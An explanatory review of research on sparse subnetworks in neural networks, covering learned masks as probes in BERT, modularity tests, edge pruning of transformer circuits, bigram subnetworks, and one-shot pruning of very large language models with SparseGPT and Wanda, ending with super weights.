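They tested BERT on three tasks: tagging each word's part of speech, parsing (working out which word each word depends on and how), and finding names in text. In most experiments, one gate covered all the weights leading to a unit. For comparison, they trained an ordinary probe with one hidden layer. They ran both methods on pretrained BERT, a copy with random layers but trained embeddings, and a fully random copy. The scores in the table are out of 100.

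| Task | Method | Pretrained BERT | Random layers, trained embeddings | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | Ordinary probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Parsing | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | Ordinary probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | Ordinary probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

The trained layers add about 33 points on parsing, which is good evidence that they hold information about sentence structure. They add only 6 on parts of speech, probably because most words have one usual part of speech and the embedding already identifies the word. A score of 93.4 is less impressive given that a subnetwork of an entirely random BERT gets 71.5.

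The subnetwork method beats the ordinary probe on pretrained BERT in all three tasks. Cao and colleagues also conclude that it is worse at learning tasks from scratch, as a good probe should be, though the evidence for this is weaker. The two methods differ greatly on names when all of BERT's weights are random, but they are within 1.3 points of each other on every task when only the layers are random.

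Their best argument that the mask itself doesn't encode the solution comes from a test with a very small mask. They used one gate for each of BERT's 72 weight matrices instead of one per unit, which made the mask 72 bits. That is too few to hold the rules of English grammar, yet the subnetwork still scored well on parts of speech and parsing, while the ordinary probe's accuracy fell steeply at about 20,000 bits. But both methods also train a classifier on BERT's output, and the count leaves out its weights. The comparison between the methods is still fair, but the search learned more than the 72 bits in the mask.

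The subnetworks also differed in location. In pretrained BERT, the part-of-speech subnetwork was mainly in the lower layers, the parsing subnetwork was higher up, and the one for names was higher still. Earlier work with probes had found the same order. In the copy with random layers, the subnetworks were spread evenly across the layers. It is not obvious why a mask that had built its own solution would reproduce the order found in pretrained BERT, so the location is a second piece of evidence that the search found something BERT had learned.

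### Whether networks split a task into parts

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used learned masks to test whether networks divide work into parts and reuse them, as a person who can add and multiply uses the same addition for every sum. The masks' gates are strictly 0 or 1 whenever the network computes an output, and in-between values are used only to calculate the gradient. They chose this design because a partly open gate rescales a weight, which could change the function the network performs.

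Csordás and colleagues trained a network to add or multiply two-digit numbers and output the last two digits of the result, with an extra input specifying the operation. They then learned one mask from addition examples and another from multiplication examples. The two masks shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle, so the network had separated the operations to some extent. When they applied the addition mask to a simple feedforward network, it tended to add the numbers even when the input specified multiplication. An LSTM, a network that processes its input step by step, tended to give invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined.

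The next experiment tested whether networks reuse weights for the same operation. A network received four numbers and had to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$, for which one adding mechanism would be enough. In the feedforward network, the mask learned on the first sum gave 100% accuracy on that sum and 1% on the second. The opposite mask, which removes exactly the weights the first mask keeps, gave 20% on the first sum and 94% on the second. The LSTM separated the sums more cleanly, with 2% and 100% under the opposite mask. Both networks had learned addition twice, in different weights. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on whether two tasks use the same inputs and outputs than on whether they need the same operation.

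Csordás and colleagues found a similar lack of reuse in networks trained on SCAN, a dataset in which commands must be translated into actions, such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". They trained an LSTM and a transformer on the full range of commands, then learned masks from a subset that contained "jump" only by itself. The masked networks did much worse on commands that combined "jump" with other words. The researchers argue that a network with a general rule for "twice" would have kept it after masking, since the subset still contained "twice" with other verbs. On this view, the networks had stored some combinations separately.

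Another possible explanation is that the mask could discard a rule the full network uses, because the penalty favours small subnetworks and a shortcut that works on the subset may need fewer weights than the general rule. Csordás and colleagues knew of the supermask result and tested whether their masks changed the computation. They masked only the early layers or only the late layers and left the rest intact. If the mask had created a new mechanism, its activations should not have worked with the unmasked layers. In almost every case, accuracy dropped only slightly.

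The exception was a large feedforward network on the two-sums task, when the researchers masked its early layers. A smaller version passed the test. They suspect that the large network had several redundant pathways for each sum and that the mask cut some of them in half. Such redundancy would also make it harder to call any one subnetwork the mechanism for a task.

Their masks were stable in at least one setting. For each of ten image networks, they chose ten pairs of classes and learned two masks per pair. Of the weights kept by at least one mask, an average of 93% were kept by both. Because both masks came from the same trained network, this measures the stability of the search and doesn't show whether a network trained from another seed would contain a similar subnetwork.

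In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) designed a more direct test of whether a network contains separate parts. They trained image models to find the one picture out of four that broke a rule with two conditions, such as one shape being inside another and also touching it. A network could do this by checking the two conditions separately or by learning what the whole pattern looks like. They ran a similar test on a small BERT, using sentences whose subject and verb had to agree in number.

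For each condition, they learned a mask that let the network evaluate that condition alone. They used continuous sparsification, which has no random draws and makes the sigmoid steeper as training goes on, so that every gate ends near 0 or 1. Each subnetwork then had to pass two tests. By itself, it should do better on its own condition than on the other. When they removed it from the full model, the model should get worse on that condition and stay good at the other.

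The removal test helps rule out the possibility that a mask assembled a detector for "inside" out of weights that the full model uses for other things. If it had, removing those weights from the full model would not be expected to harm "inside" more than "touching". Lepori and colleagues report that many models had separable parts, although most did not divide the task perfectly. Pretraining made the separation more consistent in the language models. These findings are compatible with the two-sums result, because separate parts for different conditions are a kind of specialisation, and a network can specialise without reusing anything.

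### Pruning connections in a model with 13 billion parameters

The networks discussed so far are all small. To handle larger ones, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) puts the gates on connections between components instead of on weights. The components are attention heads and MLP layers. A connection, or edge, runs from each component to every later one that can take its output as input, and the edge's gate controls whether the later component receives that output.

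Closing a gate applies a form of resampling ablation. For each example, they prepare a corrupted version with a small change that alters the right answer. For "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a corrupted version could have different names. They run the full model on the corrupted version and save the outputs $\tilde y_j$ of all components. Component $i$ then receives

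$$
\sum_{j<i}\big(z_{ji}\,y_j+(1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big),
$$

where $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ on the original example and $z_{ji}$ is the gate. A shut gate therefore passes on a realistic signal that lacks the information the task needs. The loss compares the circuit's predictions with the full model's predictions, not with the correct answers, so the search aims for fidelity of output from the start.

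Two older methods look for the same kind of circuit. ACDC removes connections one at a time and checks the effect of each removal, while edge attribution patching estimates the importance of all connections at once with a linear approximation. Bhaskar and colleagues compared both methods with edge pruning on GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, using 200 sentences like the one about the mango and removing 96.6% of the connections. ACDC took over five hours, and its circuit differed from the full model by 0.92 on a measure where 0 means identical predictions. Edge attribution patching took 21 seconds, with a difference of 3.47. Edge pruning took 46 minutes, with a difference of 0.25.

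Edge pruning also exactly recovered the circuits of two tiny transformers. A compiler had built both from written programs, so their correct circuits were known in advance. A language model can't be checked this way because it wasn't compiled from a known program.

The largest model they searched was CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code. The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "(not False) and True". They searched for one circuit using a prompt that stated the task as an instruction, and for another using a prompt with three solved examples. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs. In the table, agreement is the percentage of test items on which the circuit and the full model gave the same answer.

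| | Connections kept | Accuracy, instruction | Agreement, instruction | Accuracy, examples | Agreement, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0 | 100 | 89.3 | 100 |
| Circuit found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.3 | 90.0 | 74.5 | 79.0 |
| Circuit found with examples | 1,464 | 75.8 | 84.5 | 87.3 | 91.3 |
| Connections in both circuits | 653 | 72.5 | 79.8 | 68.3 | 72.5 |

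The circuits have less than 0.04% of the full model's connections and come within 3 points of its accuracy in their own settings, but they agree with it less often than this suggests. The instruction circuit gives a different answer from the full model on one item in ten, so some of its correct answers are to items that the full model gets wrong. It is a good but imperfect approximation when judged by fidelity, which is a stricter standard than accuracy.

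The two circuits share 653 connections, whereas random circuits of the same sizes would share fewer than one on average. Each circuit also works fairly well in the other's setting. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model uses largely the same mechanism for instructions and examples, with some additional parts for each.

These results don't show that 0.04% of the model's weights can evaluate logical expressions, because a component keeps all its weights if it has any connection in the circuit, and the shut connections carry activations from a complete run of the full model. The mask itself could also contribute to the circuit's performance. Specifying 1,041 connections out of 3.87 million takes about 13,800 bits, while the 3,840 true-or-false answers in the training set take at most 3,840 bits. Bhaskar and colleagues reduced this concern by testing on separate items and training the circuit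 to imitate the model, but they did not report a search on a copy of the model with randomised weights.

The evidence is mixed on how closely a circuit describes its model. In GPT-2 small, removing a connection that mattered to the full model damaged the circuit by a similar amount. But repeating the search with 12 random seeds produced circuits that matched the model about equally well, while two circuits typically shared only 50% to 70% of their combined connections. Bhaskar and colleagues take this to mean that some connections are vital and others are interchangeable.

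Bhaskar and colleagues could explain only a little of the CodeLlama circuit. One attention head attends from "and" or "or" to the item before it. A later head attends from the following item back to that word and reads what the first head wrote there. Together the two heads might compute the value of a simple expression. Even a circuit with about a thousand connections remains hard to understand. The researchers also warn that a circuit can match a model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

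### Bigram subnetworks

A bigram model predicts each token from the token just before it. After "New", it gives a high probability to "York", whatever the rest of the sentence is about. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for parts of language models that behave this way. They chose bigrams because the prediction is simple and easy to interpret, yet defined for every input, unlike a task such as choosing the right name in a sentence. Researchers could then add other circuits to a bigram subnetwork and see what changes.

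They searched in Pythia and GPT-2 models with 70 million to about 1 billion parameters, using continuous sparsification with one gate per weight. The gates covered the attention and MLP layers but not the token embeddings, the output matrix that turns final activations into token scores, or the small normalisation parameters, all of which stayed in place. If $P(x)$ is the bigram distribution for an input $x$ and $M$ is the mask, the loss was

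$$
\text{CrossEntropy}\big(P(x),\,\text{MaskedModel}_M(x)\big)+\lambda\,\frac{\lVert M\rVert_1}{|M|}.
$$

The first term is small when the masked model predicts the same tokens as the bigram model, and the second is the average value of the gates. Chang and Bergen repeated the search with eight values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,000 to get subnetworks of different sizes. Each search took four to twelve hours on one GPU.

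A subnetwork's score was the correlation between its surprisals and those of the bigram model. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the actual next token. The full Pythia 1B model has a correlation of 0.63 with the bigram model, since it uses far more context than one token. A subnetwork with 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of the 805 million that the gates covered, reached 0.959. The best subnetwork reached 0.987. In every model, the correlation levelled off at around 10 million weights, so bigger models did not need bigger bigram subnetworks.

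Most of the chosen weights were in MLP layers, and the first MLP layer had more than any other. Chang and Bergen connected this to what the first layer does in the full model. Activations start as representations of the current token and must end as predictions of the next one. To measure this change, they fitted linear maps from each layer's activations to the starting and final activations, and calculated how much rotation each map needed. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increased the rotation back to the starting activations from 0 to 56 degrees and reduced the rotation to the final ones from 71 to 46. The bigram subnetworks also rotated activations sharply in the first layer. Random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each part of the model rotated them much less.

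Early in training, language models pass through a stage in which their predictions resemble bigrams, before they learn to use more context. Chang and Bergen searched for subnetworks that reproduce bigram predictions in copies of Pythia 1B saved at 16 points in training. At step 4,000, well after the full model had begun to move away from bigrams, a subnetwork of half a million weights could reach a correlation of about 0.95 with bigram predictions. By the final step, 143,000, the same number of weights reached 0.92. The bigram predictions had become harder to extract with few weights, perhaps because the model had begun to use the same weights for more subtle predictions.

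#### The sparsest subnetworks for the whole task

Chang and Bergen then trained masks to match the full model's predictions on ordinary text, as someone would to find the most important small part of a model. Although this search did not target bigrams, the sparsest subnetworks' predictions correlated more with bigram predictions than with the full model's.

This search in a real language model optimised only for fidelity, yet it found an unfaithful subnetwork. When very few weights may remain, the mask that best imitates the full model computes something much simpler, because predicting from bigrams gives the largest improvement per weight. A small subnetwork that predicts text tolerably well may therefore reveal little about how the model handles longer contexts.

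The masks from the two searches also shared many weights. In Pythia 1B, the subnetwork for the whole task had only 0.93% of the weights but included 38% of the bigram subnetwork. That overlap is 15 times what would be expected by chance, after accounting for both masks favouring the same layers.

Removing the bigram subnetwork from the full model damaged its predictions about as much as removing the slightly larger subnetwork for the whole task, and sometimes more. The model then produced incoherent text that repeated one common token. Removing the same number of random weights from the same layers had almost no effect. The chosen weights clearly matter, but it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from losing bigram predictions in particular. The random weights were not matched to the chosen ones in magnitude, and removing large weights generally does more harm than removing small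 ones.

#### The same search in random models

An appendix to the paper includes results for the random-weight baseline, which make the findings harder to interpret. The table gives the correlation with bigrams for subnetworks that Chang and Bergen found with no sparsity penalty.

| Model | Full model, no mask | Mask on trained model | Mask on random model | Mask on random layers with trained embeddings |
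|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.787 | 0.965 |
| GPT-2 small (retrained copy) | 0.680 | 0.987 | 0.759 | 0.974 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 | 0.896 | 0.986 |

The search did worse when all the weights were random than when they were trained, as it should if the trained models had learned something that helps. But when the random layers had trained embeddings and a trained output matrix, a mask over those layers could produce bigram predictions about as well as a mask over trained layers. The mask was still needed to connect the embeddings to the output matrix, since with all the layers switched off the correlation in Pythia 1B was only 0.628.

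Without a penalty, a mask keeps roughly half of the weights, and specifying it takes hundreds of millions of bits in Pythia 1B. The table therefore doesn't show whether random layers could do the same with 0.17% of their weights, though even a mask that sparse takes more than 14 million bits to specify. A baseline at equal sparsity would be more informative.

Chang and Bergen acknowledge that their search might be too powerful a probe. They rely on the removal experiments, the overlap and the rotation in the first layer as evidence that the subnetworks are more than arbitrary sets of weights. They do not claim that a full model makes bigram predictions internally and then refines them. The subnetwork is consistent with that idea, but a model could contain weights that produce bigram predictions in isolation without ever producing them as an intermediate step.

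### When a compact subnetwork forms, and when it doesn't

In very small networks, researchers can watch a subnetwork form during training. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later answers new ones correctly. The task was sparse parity, in which the network has to output whether a few fixed positions in a string of bits contain an odd number of ones, without being given the positions.

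Merrill and colleagues found that the late improvement on sparse parity coincided with the appearance of a sparse subnetwork that dominated the network's predictions. The weights of a few units grew quickly while those of the other units slowly shrank. The paper describes this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that generalises poorly and a sparse one that generalises well. This is stronger evidence than a good score after a mask search, because the subnetwork takes over the full network's predictions when the network's behaviour changes. But a compact subnetwork would be expected for sparse parity because, unlike predicting ordinary text, the task has a solution that needs only a few inputs.

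Some behaviours of much larger models may also depend on few weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a finding by Orgad and colleagues from the same year that language models depend on a compact set of weights to generate harmful content.

Other skills are harder to isolate. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried to turn general models into small specialised ones by pruning everything that a chosen skill did not need. They found that skills often aren't confined to one set of removable components, a result that superposition would produce. Pruning could still produce better specialised models than distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, so a subnetwork can be useful even when it doesn't match the skill exactly. They also tried an extra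 training penalty that moves a desired skill into components that pruning can keep. This makes the subnetwork easier to extract, but the subnetwork then describes the model after that training, not the original one.

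## Pruning models of up to 176 billion parameters, from 2023

Learning a gate for every connection in CodeLlama-13B took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) pruned models more than ten times as large in about four hours on a single GPU. They wanted to remove half of a model's weights while keeping everything the model does on ordinary text, rather than to find the subnetwork behind one behaviour.

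Until then, accurate pruning had meant retraining the network afterwards to recover lost performance, which takes an enormous amount of computation for a model with 175 billion parameters. Frantar and Alistarh used one-shot pruning, which removes the weights once, without retraining. One-shot methods already existed for small models, but the fastest accurate one, AdaPrune, took 4.3 hours on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and would have taken several hundred hours on the largest models.

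### The error of one layer

One-shot methods for large models prune one layer at a time. They run some ordinary text, called calibration data, through the model and record the inputs $x$ that reach the layer. They then look for weights whose removal barely changes the layer's output. If $\Delta W$ is the change in the weights, the output changes by $\Delta W x$, and the quantity to keep small is its average squared size, $\mathbb{E}\lVert\Delta W x\rVert^2$. For a single unit whose weights change by $\Delta_1, \Delta_2, \dots$, this is

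$$
\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_j \Delta_j x_j\Big)^2=\sum_j \Delta_j^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]\;+\;\sum_{j\neq k}\Delta_j\Delta_k\,\mathbb{E}[x_jx_k].
$$

Removing weight $w_j$ means setting $\Delta_j=-w_j$. The terms in $\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]$ depend on how large each input usually is, and the terms in $\mathbb{E}[x_jx_k]$ depend on which inputs rise and fall together.

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, show that the three standard methods differ in how much of this formula they use. Magnitude pruning treats all inputs as equally large and unrelated, so the formula reduces to $\sum_j\Delta_j^2$ and the method removes the smallest weights. Wanda, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, accounts for the size of each input but not for how pairs of inputs are related. SparseGPT uses the whole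 formula and also adjusts the remaining weights.

Suppose a unit has weights 2 and 1, their inputs have typical sizes of 0.1 and 10, and one weight must be removed. Magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight, 1, which changes the output by about 10 and gives a mean squared error of $1^2\times10^2=100$. Wanda multiplies each weight by the size of its input, giving scores of 0.2 and 10, and removes the weight with the lower score, 2. The mean squared error is then $2^2\times0.1^2=0.04$.

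Differences this large occur in language models. Sun and colleagues cite Dettmers and colleagues, who found that a few activations are about 100 times larger than the rest in models above roughly 6 billion parameters.

Now suppose that a unit has two weights of 1 and that its two inputs are always equal. Magnitude pruning and Wanda both score the weights equally, and removing either one halves the output. Doubling the remaining weight to 2 restores the original output. Adjusting the remaining weight also helps when the inputs are similar but not identical. If each input has a mean square of 1 and their average product is 0.9, raising the remaining weight to 1.9 reduces the mean squared error from 1 to 0.19.

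This example shows why masks are hard to interpret. Nothing in the model determines which of the two weights should survive, so a slightly different sample of text could reverse the choice. Two searches would then return different masks for the same computation, and a stability check that compared the masks weight by weight would show a difference of little significance.

Fidelity is also harder to judge. The pruned unit's output exactly matches the original's on the calibration data, but the surviving weight has a value that wasn't in the original model. Someone reading the pruned unit would wrongly conclude that the original unit ignores one input and relies on the other twice as much as it does. If the two inputs differed on some unusual text, the pruned unit's output would differ from the original's.

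### How SparseGPT corrects the surviving weights

SparseGPT gets its corrections from a formula published in 1993 as part of a method called Optimal Brain Surgeon. Let $H$ be the matrix of average products $\mathbb{E}[x_jx_k]$. If weight $w_m$ is removed, the best change to all the weights of that unit, and the error that remains after it, are

$$
\delta=-\frac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}\,H^{-1}_{:,m},\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}.
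$$

The error $\varepsilon$ is also the score for choosing which weights to remove. It is small when a weight is small, when its input is small, or when other inputs can substitute for that input. Sun and colleagues show that ignoring the products of different inputs reduces the score to the square of Wanda's.

Applying the formula exactly would take too long, because each row of the weight matrix loses different weights and needs its own matrix inversion. For a transformer, the time would grow with the fourth power of the layer's width. SparseGPT instead goes through the columns of the matrix from left to right, and when it removes a weight, it adjusts only the weights further to the right in the same row. All the rows can then share one sequence of inverses, so the time grows with the third power of the width. In a test on half the layers of a 2.7-billion-parameter model, this shortcut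 made the layer error about 20% higher on average than exact correction with the same mask.

The left-to-right order is arbitrary. Frantar and Alistarh kept the order in which the inputs were stored, and *ROSE* (2026) changes it to make SparseGPT more accurate. A choice with no meaning for the model can therefore affect which weights survive and their final values. Frantar and Alistarh also repeated the pruning of the 2.7-billion-parameter model with five random samples of calibration text. Perplexity averaged 13.52, with a standard deviation of 0.075. The score was therefore stable across samples, but the masks could still have been quite different.

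### OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B

Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Frantar and Alistarh pruned the whole OPT family to 50% sparsity, leaving only the embeddings and the output matrix dense. The table gives perplexity before and after pruning on Wikipedia articles (WikiText2) and web pages (C4). The calibration data, 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, also came from C4, but from its training portion.

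| Parameters | WikiText2, dense | WikiText2, 50% sparse | Change | C4, dense | C4, 50% sparse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 27.66 | 36.85 | +33% | 26.56 | 33.42 | +26% |
| 350M | 22.00 | 31.58 | +44% | 22.59 | 29.18 | +29% |
| 1.3B | 14.62 | 17.46 | +19% | 16.07 | 19.36 | +20% |
| 2.7B | 12.47 | 13.48 | +8% | 14.32 | 15.78 | +10% |
| 6.7B | 10.86 | 11.55 | +6% | 12.71 | 13.73 | +8% |
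| 13B | 10.13 | 11.17 | +10% | 12.06 | 12.97 | +8% |
| 30B | 9.56 | 9.79 | +2% | 11.45 | 11.97 | +5% |
| 66B | 9.34 | 9.32 | 0% | 10.99 | 11.41 | +4% |
| 175B | 8.35 | 8.21 | −2% | 10.13 | 10.36 | +2% |

Larger models in this family clearly lose less from pruning. OPT-175B's slight improvement on WikiText2 is probably a quirk of that dataset, since its perplexity rose a little on C4 and a third dataset. On five tasks with no examples in the prompt, its average accuracy was 70.3% before pruning and 70.5% after.

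Magnitude pruning to 50% sparsity made the same model unusable, raising its perplexity on WikiText2 to about 43,000. Magnitude pruning could remove only 10% of the model's weights before the damage became serious, while SparseGPT could remove 60% for a comparable rise in perplexity. BLOOM-176B tolerated magnitude pruning better, up to 30% sparsity, and SparseGPT reached 50% with similar degradation. SparseGPT pruned either model in less than four and a half hours.

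These were the largest openly available dense language models in January 2023, so the results show that very large, general models also contain sparse subnetworks. But half of OPT-175B is still about 88 billion weights, which is too many for anyone to interpret. The subnetwork also does everything the full model does, so it doesn't isolate the weights behind any particular behaviour.

SparseGPT and Wanda are designed to preserve each layer's output, and they don't use any measure of whether the model's predictions are right. The pruned model's abilities therefore almost certainly come from the original training. This is an advantage over the learned masks of smaller studies, which can encode a solution of their own.

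### Wanda and exact subnetworks

Wanda scores each weight by its absolute value multiplied by the size of its input, $|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$, where $X_j$ collects input $j$ over all the calibration tokens. It compares only weights that lead into the same unit, so every unit keeps the same share of its inputs. The dense LLaMA-7B model has a perplexity of 5.68. At 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning raised this to 17.29. Scoring weights with their inputs gave 7.95, and also comparing within units gave 7.26. Comparing within units didn't bring the same benefit in image classifiers, and Sun and colleagues don't know why language models are different.

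Because Wanda needs no matrix inversions, it computes its scores for LLaMA-65B in 5.6 seconds, compared with 1,353 seconds for SparseGPT. In the next table, accuracy is the average over seven tasks, perplexity is measured on WikiText, and every sparse model has had half of its weights removed.

| Model | Accuracy, dense | Accuracy, Wanda | Perplexity, dense | Perplexity, Wanda | Change in perplexity |
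|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 60.0 | 54.2 | 5.68 | 7.26 | +28% |
| LLaMA-13B | 62.6 | 59.3 | 5.09 | 6.15 | +21% |
| LLaMA-30B | 65.4 | 63.6 | 4.77 | 5.24 | +10% |
| LLaMA-65B | 67.0 | 66.7 | 3.56 | 4.57 | +28% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 59.7 | 56.2 | 5.12 | 6.42 | +25% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 63.0 | 60.8 | 4.57 | 5.56 | +22% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 67.1 | 67.0 | 3.12 | 3.98 | +28% |

Sun and colleagues point out that the gap in accuracy almost disappears in the largest models. Perplexity, however, rises by about the same proportion at 65 and 70 billion parameters as at 7 billion, which means that the average loss rises by about the same amount. SparseGPT's results on these models are nearly identical, so the pattern isn't specific to Wanda. Multiple-choice tasks are less sensitive, since the model only has to assign the right answer a higher probability than a few others. The claim that larger models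 are easier to prune therefore holds for OPT on both accuracy and perplexity, but for LLaMA only on accuracy.

Wanda leaves the surviving weights unchanged. Sun and colleagues conclude that large language models have sparse subnetworks that are "exact", whereas SparseGPT finds a sparse model near the original weights. This matters for interpretation because every weight in an exact subnetwork is also a weight of the model one wants to understand.

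The conclusion depends on the sparsity, though. At 50%, adding a weight correction to Wanda made no real difference on LLaMA-7B (perplexity was 7.32 with it and 7.26 without). At 70%, it reduced perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65, which is still more than five times that of the dense model. Apparently the second kind of redundancy, in which one weight can be adjusted to make up for the loss of another, becomes important only after pruning has removed the weights that barely matter. Beyond that point, a subnetwork needs changed weights to perform tolerably, so it is no longer an exact part of the original model.

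### Where one-shot pruning fails

The largest dense models in pruning studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to have about 70 billion parameters, less than half the size of OPT-175B. *Thanos* (2025) compares methods on LLaMA-2-70B at 50% sparsity. Wanda averages 66.8% on seven tasks, and magnitude pruning averages 62.5%. *COMPACT* (2025) prunes LLaMA 3.1-70B by removing rare tokens from its vocabulary and whole units from its MLP layers. With about 35% removed, the model keeps over 80% of its performance.

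Removing whole structures generally does more damage than removing single weights, because it removes useful weights along with useless ones. According to *Olica* (2025), LLaMA-30B tolerates losing at most 40% of its weights this way without retraining.

Hardware can also restrict which weights are removed. Many processors skip zeros only in a regular arrangement such as the 2:4 pattern, in which two of every four consecutive weights are zero. Pruning OPT-175B to this pattern with SparseGPT raised its WikiText2 perplexity to 8.74, compared with 8.21 when any half of the weights could be removed. *SpenseGPT* (2026) reports that 2:4 models still need a lot of retraining to avoid a noticeable loss of accuracy. A 2:4 mask is a poor guide to a model's structure because it must remove two weights from every group of four, even where all four matter.

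Even with a free choice of which weights to remove, one-shot methods stop working at moderate sparsity. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Frontier*, put the limit at 50% to 60%, while *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) puts it not much beyond 70%. Better solutions to the same layer-by-layer problem have helped only a little. *OPTIMA* (2025) takes masks from existing methods and recalculates the remaining weights. On LLaMA-3 and Gemma models at 60% sparsity, it improved average accuracy in 11 of 15 combinations of model and mask, by about one percentage point overall.

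Lee and colleagues think the layer error itself is the problem. Each layer adds a small error, and these errors build up through the model. Each layer also has to reproduce what the dense layer computed, although the best sparse model might divide the computation among its layers differently. A low layer error is also only a stand-in for good predictions.

Their method, ELSA, therefore minimises the model's prediction loss directly, while allowing at most $k$ nonzero weights. It keeps two copies of the weights, one of them sparse, and trains the other to predict text while pulling it towards the sparse copy. At regular intervals it rebuilds the sparse copy from the $k$ most important weights of the trained one, continuing until the two match. On OPT-125M, going from 60% to 80% sparsity raised SparseGPT's perplexity on C4 from 49.83 to more than 1,000, but ELSA's only from 42.99 to 47.45.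 On LLaMA-2-13B at 90% sparsity, ELSA's perplexity was 27.84, while most other methods' were in the hundreds. A version that needs less memory handles models of up to 27 billion parameters.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* takes this as evidence that the limit on sparsity is "not intrinsic" to language models. That seems right if the aim is a small model that predicts text well. But ELSA exceeds the limit by retraining the weights and no longer requiring each layer to match the original. The sparse model may therefore compute its predictions differently, in which case it would reveal little about the dense model. For someone who wants a subnetwork that still works like the original layer by layer, a limit between 50% and 70% may be more relevant.

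### Why size might help

Frantar and Alistarh speculate that larger models are easier to prune because these models have more parameters than they need, but leave a proper investigation to others. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) finds a similar trend with a different kind of compression. When the training data is held fixed, larger models have shorter compressed descriptions, but the paper says the mechanism "is not clear".

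In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found that larger models compensated less well for damage than smaller ones, although one might expect larger models to have more spare components that could take over when others fail. They tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. The models had to choose between two names, a task Bhaskar and colleagues had used for GPT-2 small. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues measured how much higher each model scored the right name (say, "Mary") than the wrong one, just before the scores were turned into probabilities.

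In these models, certain attention heads find the right name and raise its score. Gupta and colleagues switched off heads that together contributed 0.5 to the score difference, then measured how far the difference fell. In the smallest model it didn't fall, because the other components added back about 0.55. In the largest it fell by 0.38, so the other components made up for only about a quarter of the loss.

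Much of the repair in the small model came from heads that normally lower the score of whichever name the model is about to predict. When the signal for "Mary" weakened, they lowered its score less. This reduction normally equals 25% of the normal score difference in the smallest model but only 5% in the largest, so easing it can restore less in a large model. Other attention heads also compensated less in the larger models. The trend was the same when Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of the important heads at lower precision, and when they removed half of the eligible attention heads.

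This is consistent with the OPT results, because SparseGPT's comparison holds the sparsity fixed, while Gupta and colleagues hold the damage fixed. Removing half of the weights may do less damage in a large model, even if the model repairs a smaller share of it. If so, the advantage of size comes from having many weights that hardly affect their own layer, rather than from backup components elsewhere. The evidence for this is thin, since Gupta and colleagues studied only one task and whole heads instead of single weights.

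This result also affects how to interpret ablation experiments. When a small model compensates for most of the damage from switching off a head, the head looks less important than it normally is. In the larger Pythia models, the drop after ablation is closer to what the head contributed.

### One weight that a model cannot lose

Most weights have little effect individually, but Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found a few exceptions. Setting one weight in Llama-7B to zero raised the model's perplexity on WikiText2 from 5.67 to 1,211 and cut its average accuracy on seven tasks from 70.1% to 35.1%. When they instead removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than this one, accuracy was 69.2%.

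They call such a weight a super weight. They found super weights in models of up to 30 billion parameters, usually one to three per model and never more than six. A super weight is in the matrix that writes the output of an MLP layer to the residual stream, normally in an early layer. One can be found with a single prompt, by looking for an enormous spike in both the input and the output of that matrix.

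The super weight of Llama-7B multiplies an activation that is already large, and the residual stream carries the resulting huge activation through all the later layers. This activation has the same size and position for every prompt. Removing the super weight shrinks it by 75% and makes the model assign more probability to common words such as "the". Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the huge activation, the model recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in some other way.

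Super weights don't explain why magnitude pruning ruins large models. The one in Llama-7B is among the largest weights, so magnitude pruning would keep it. They do show the limits of ablation as a test of what a weight represents. Almost any skill of Llama-7B would collapse without this weight, so a test of necessity would place it in the circuit for grammar, for arithmetic and for everything else. Yet its effect is nearly the same for every prompt, which makes it unlikely that it stores knowledge about any one of them. (A few whole experts play a similarly pivotal role in mixture-of-experts models, according to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*.)

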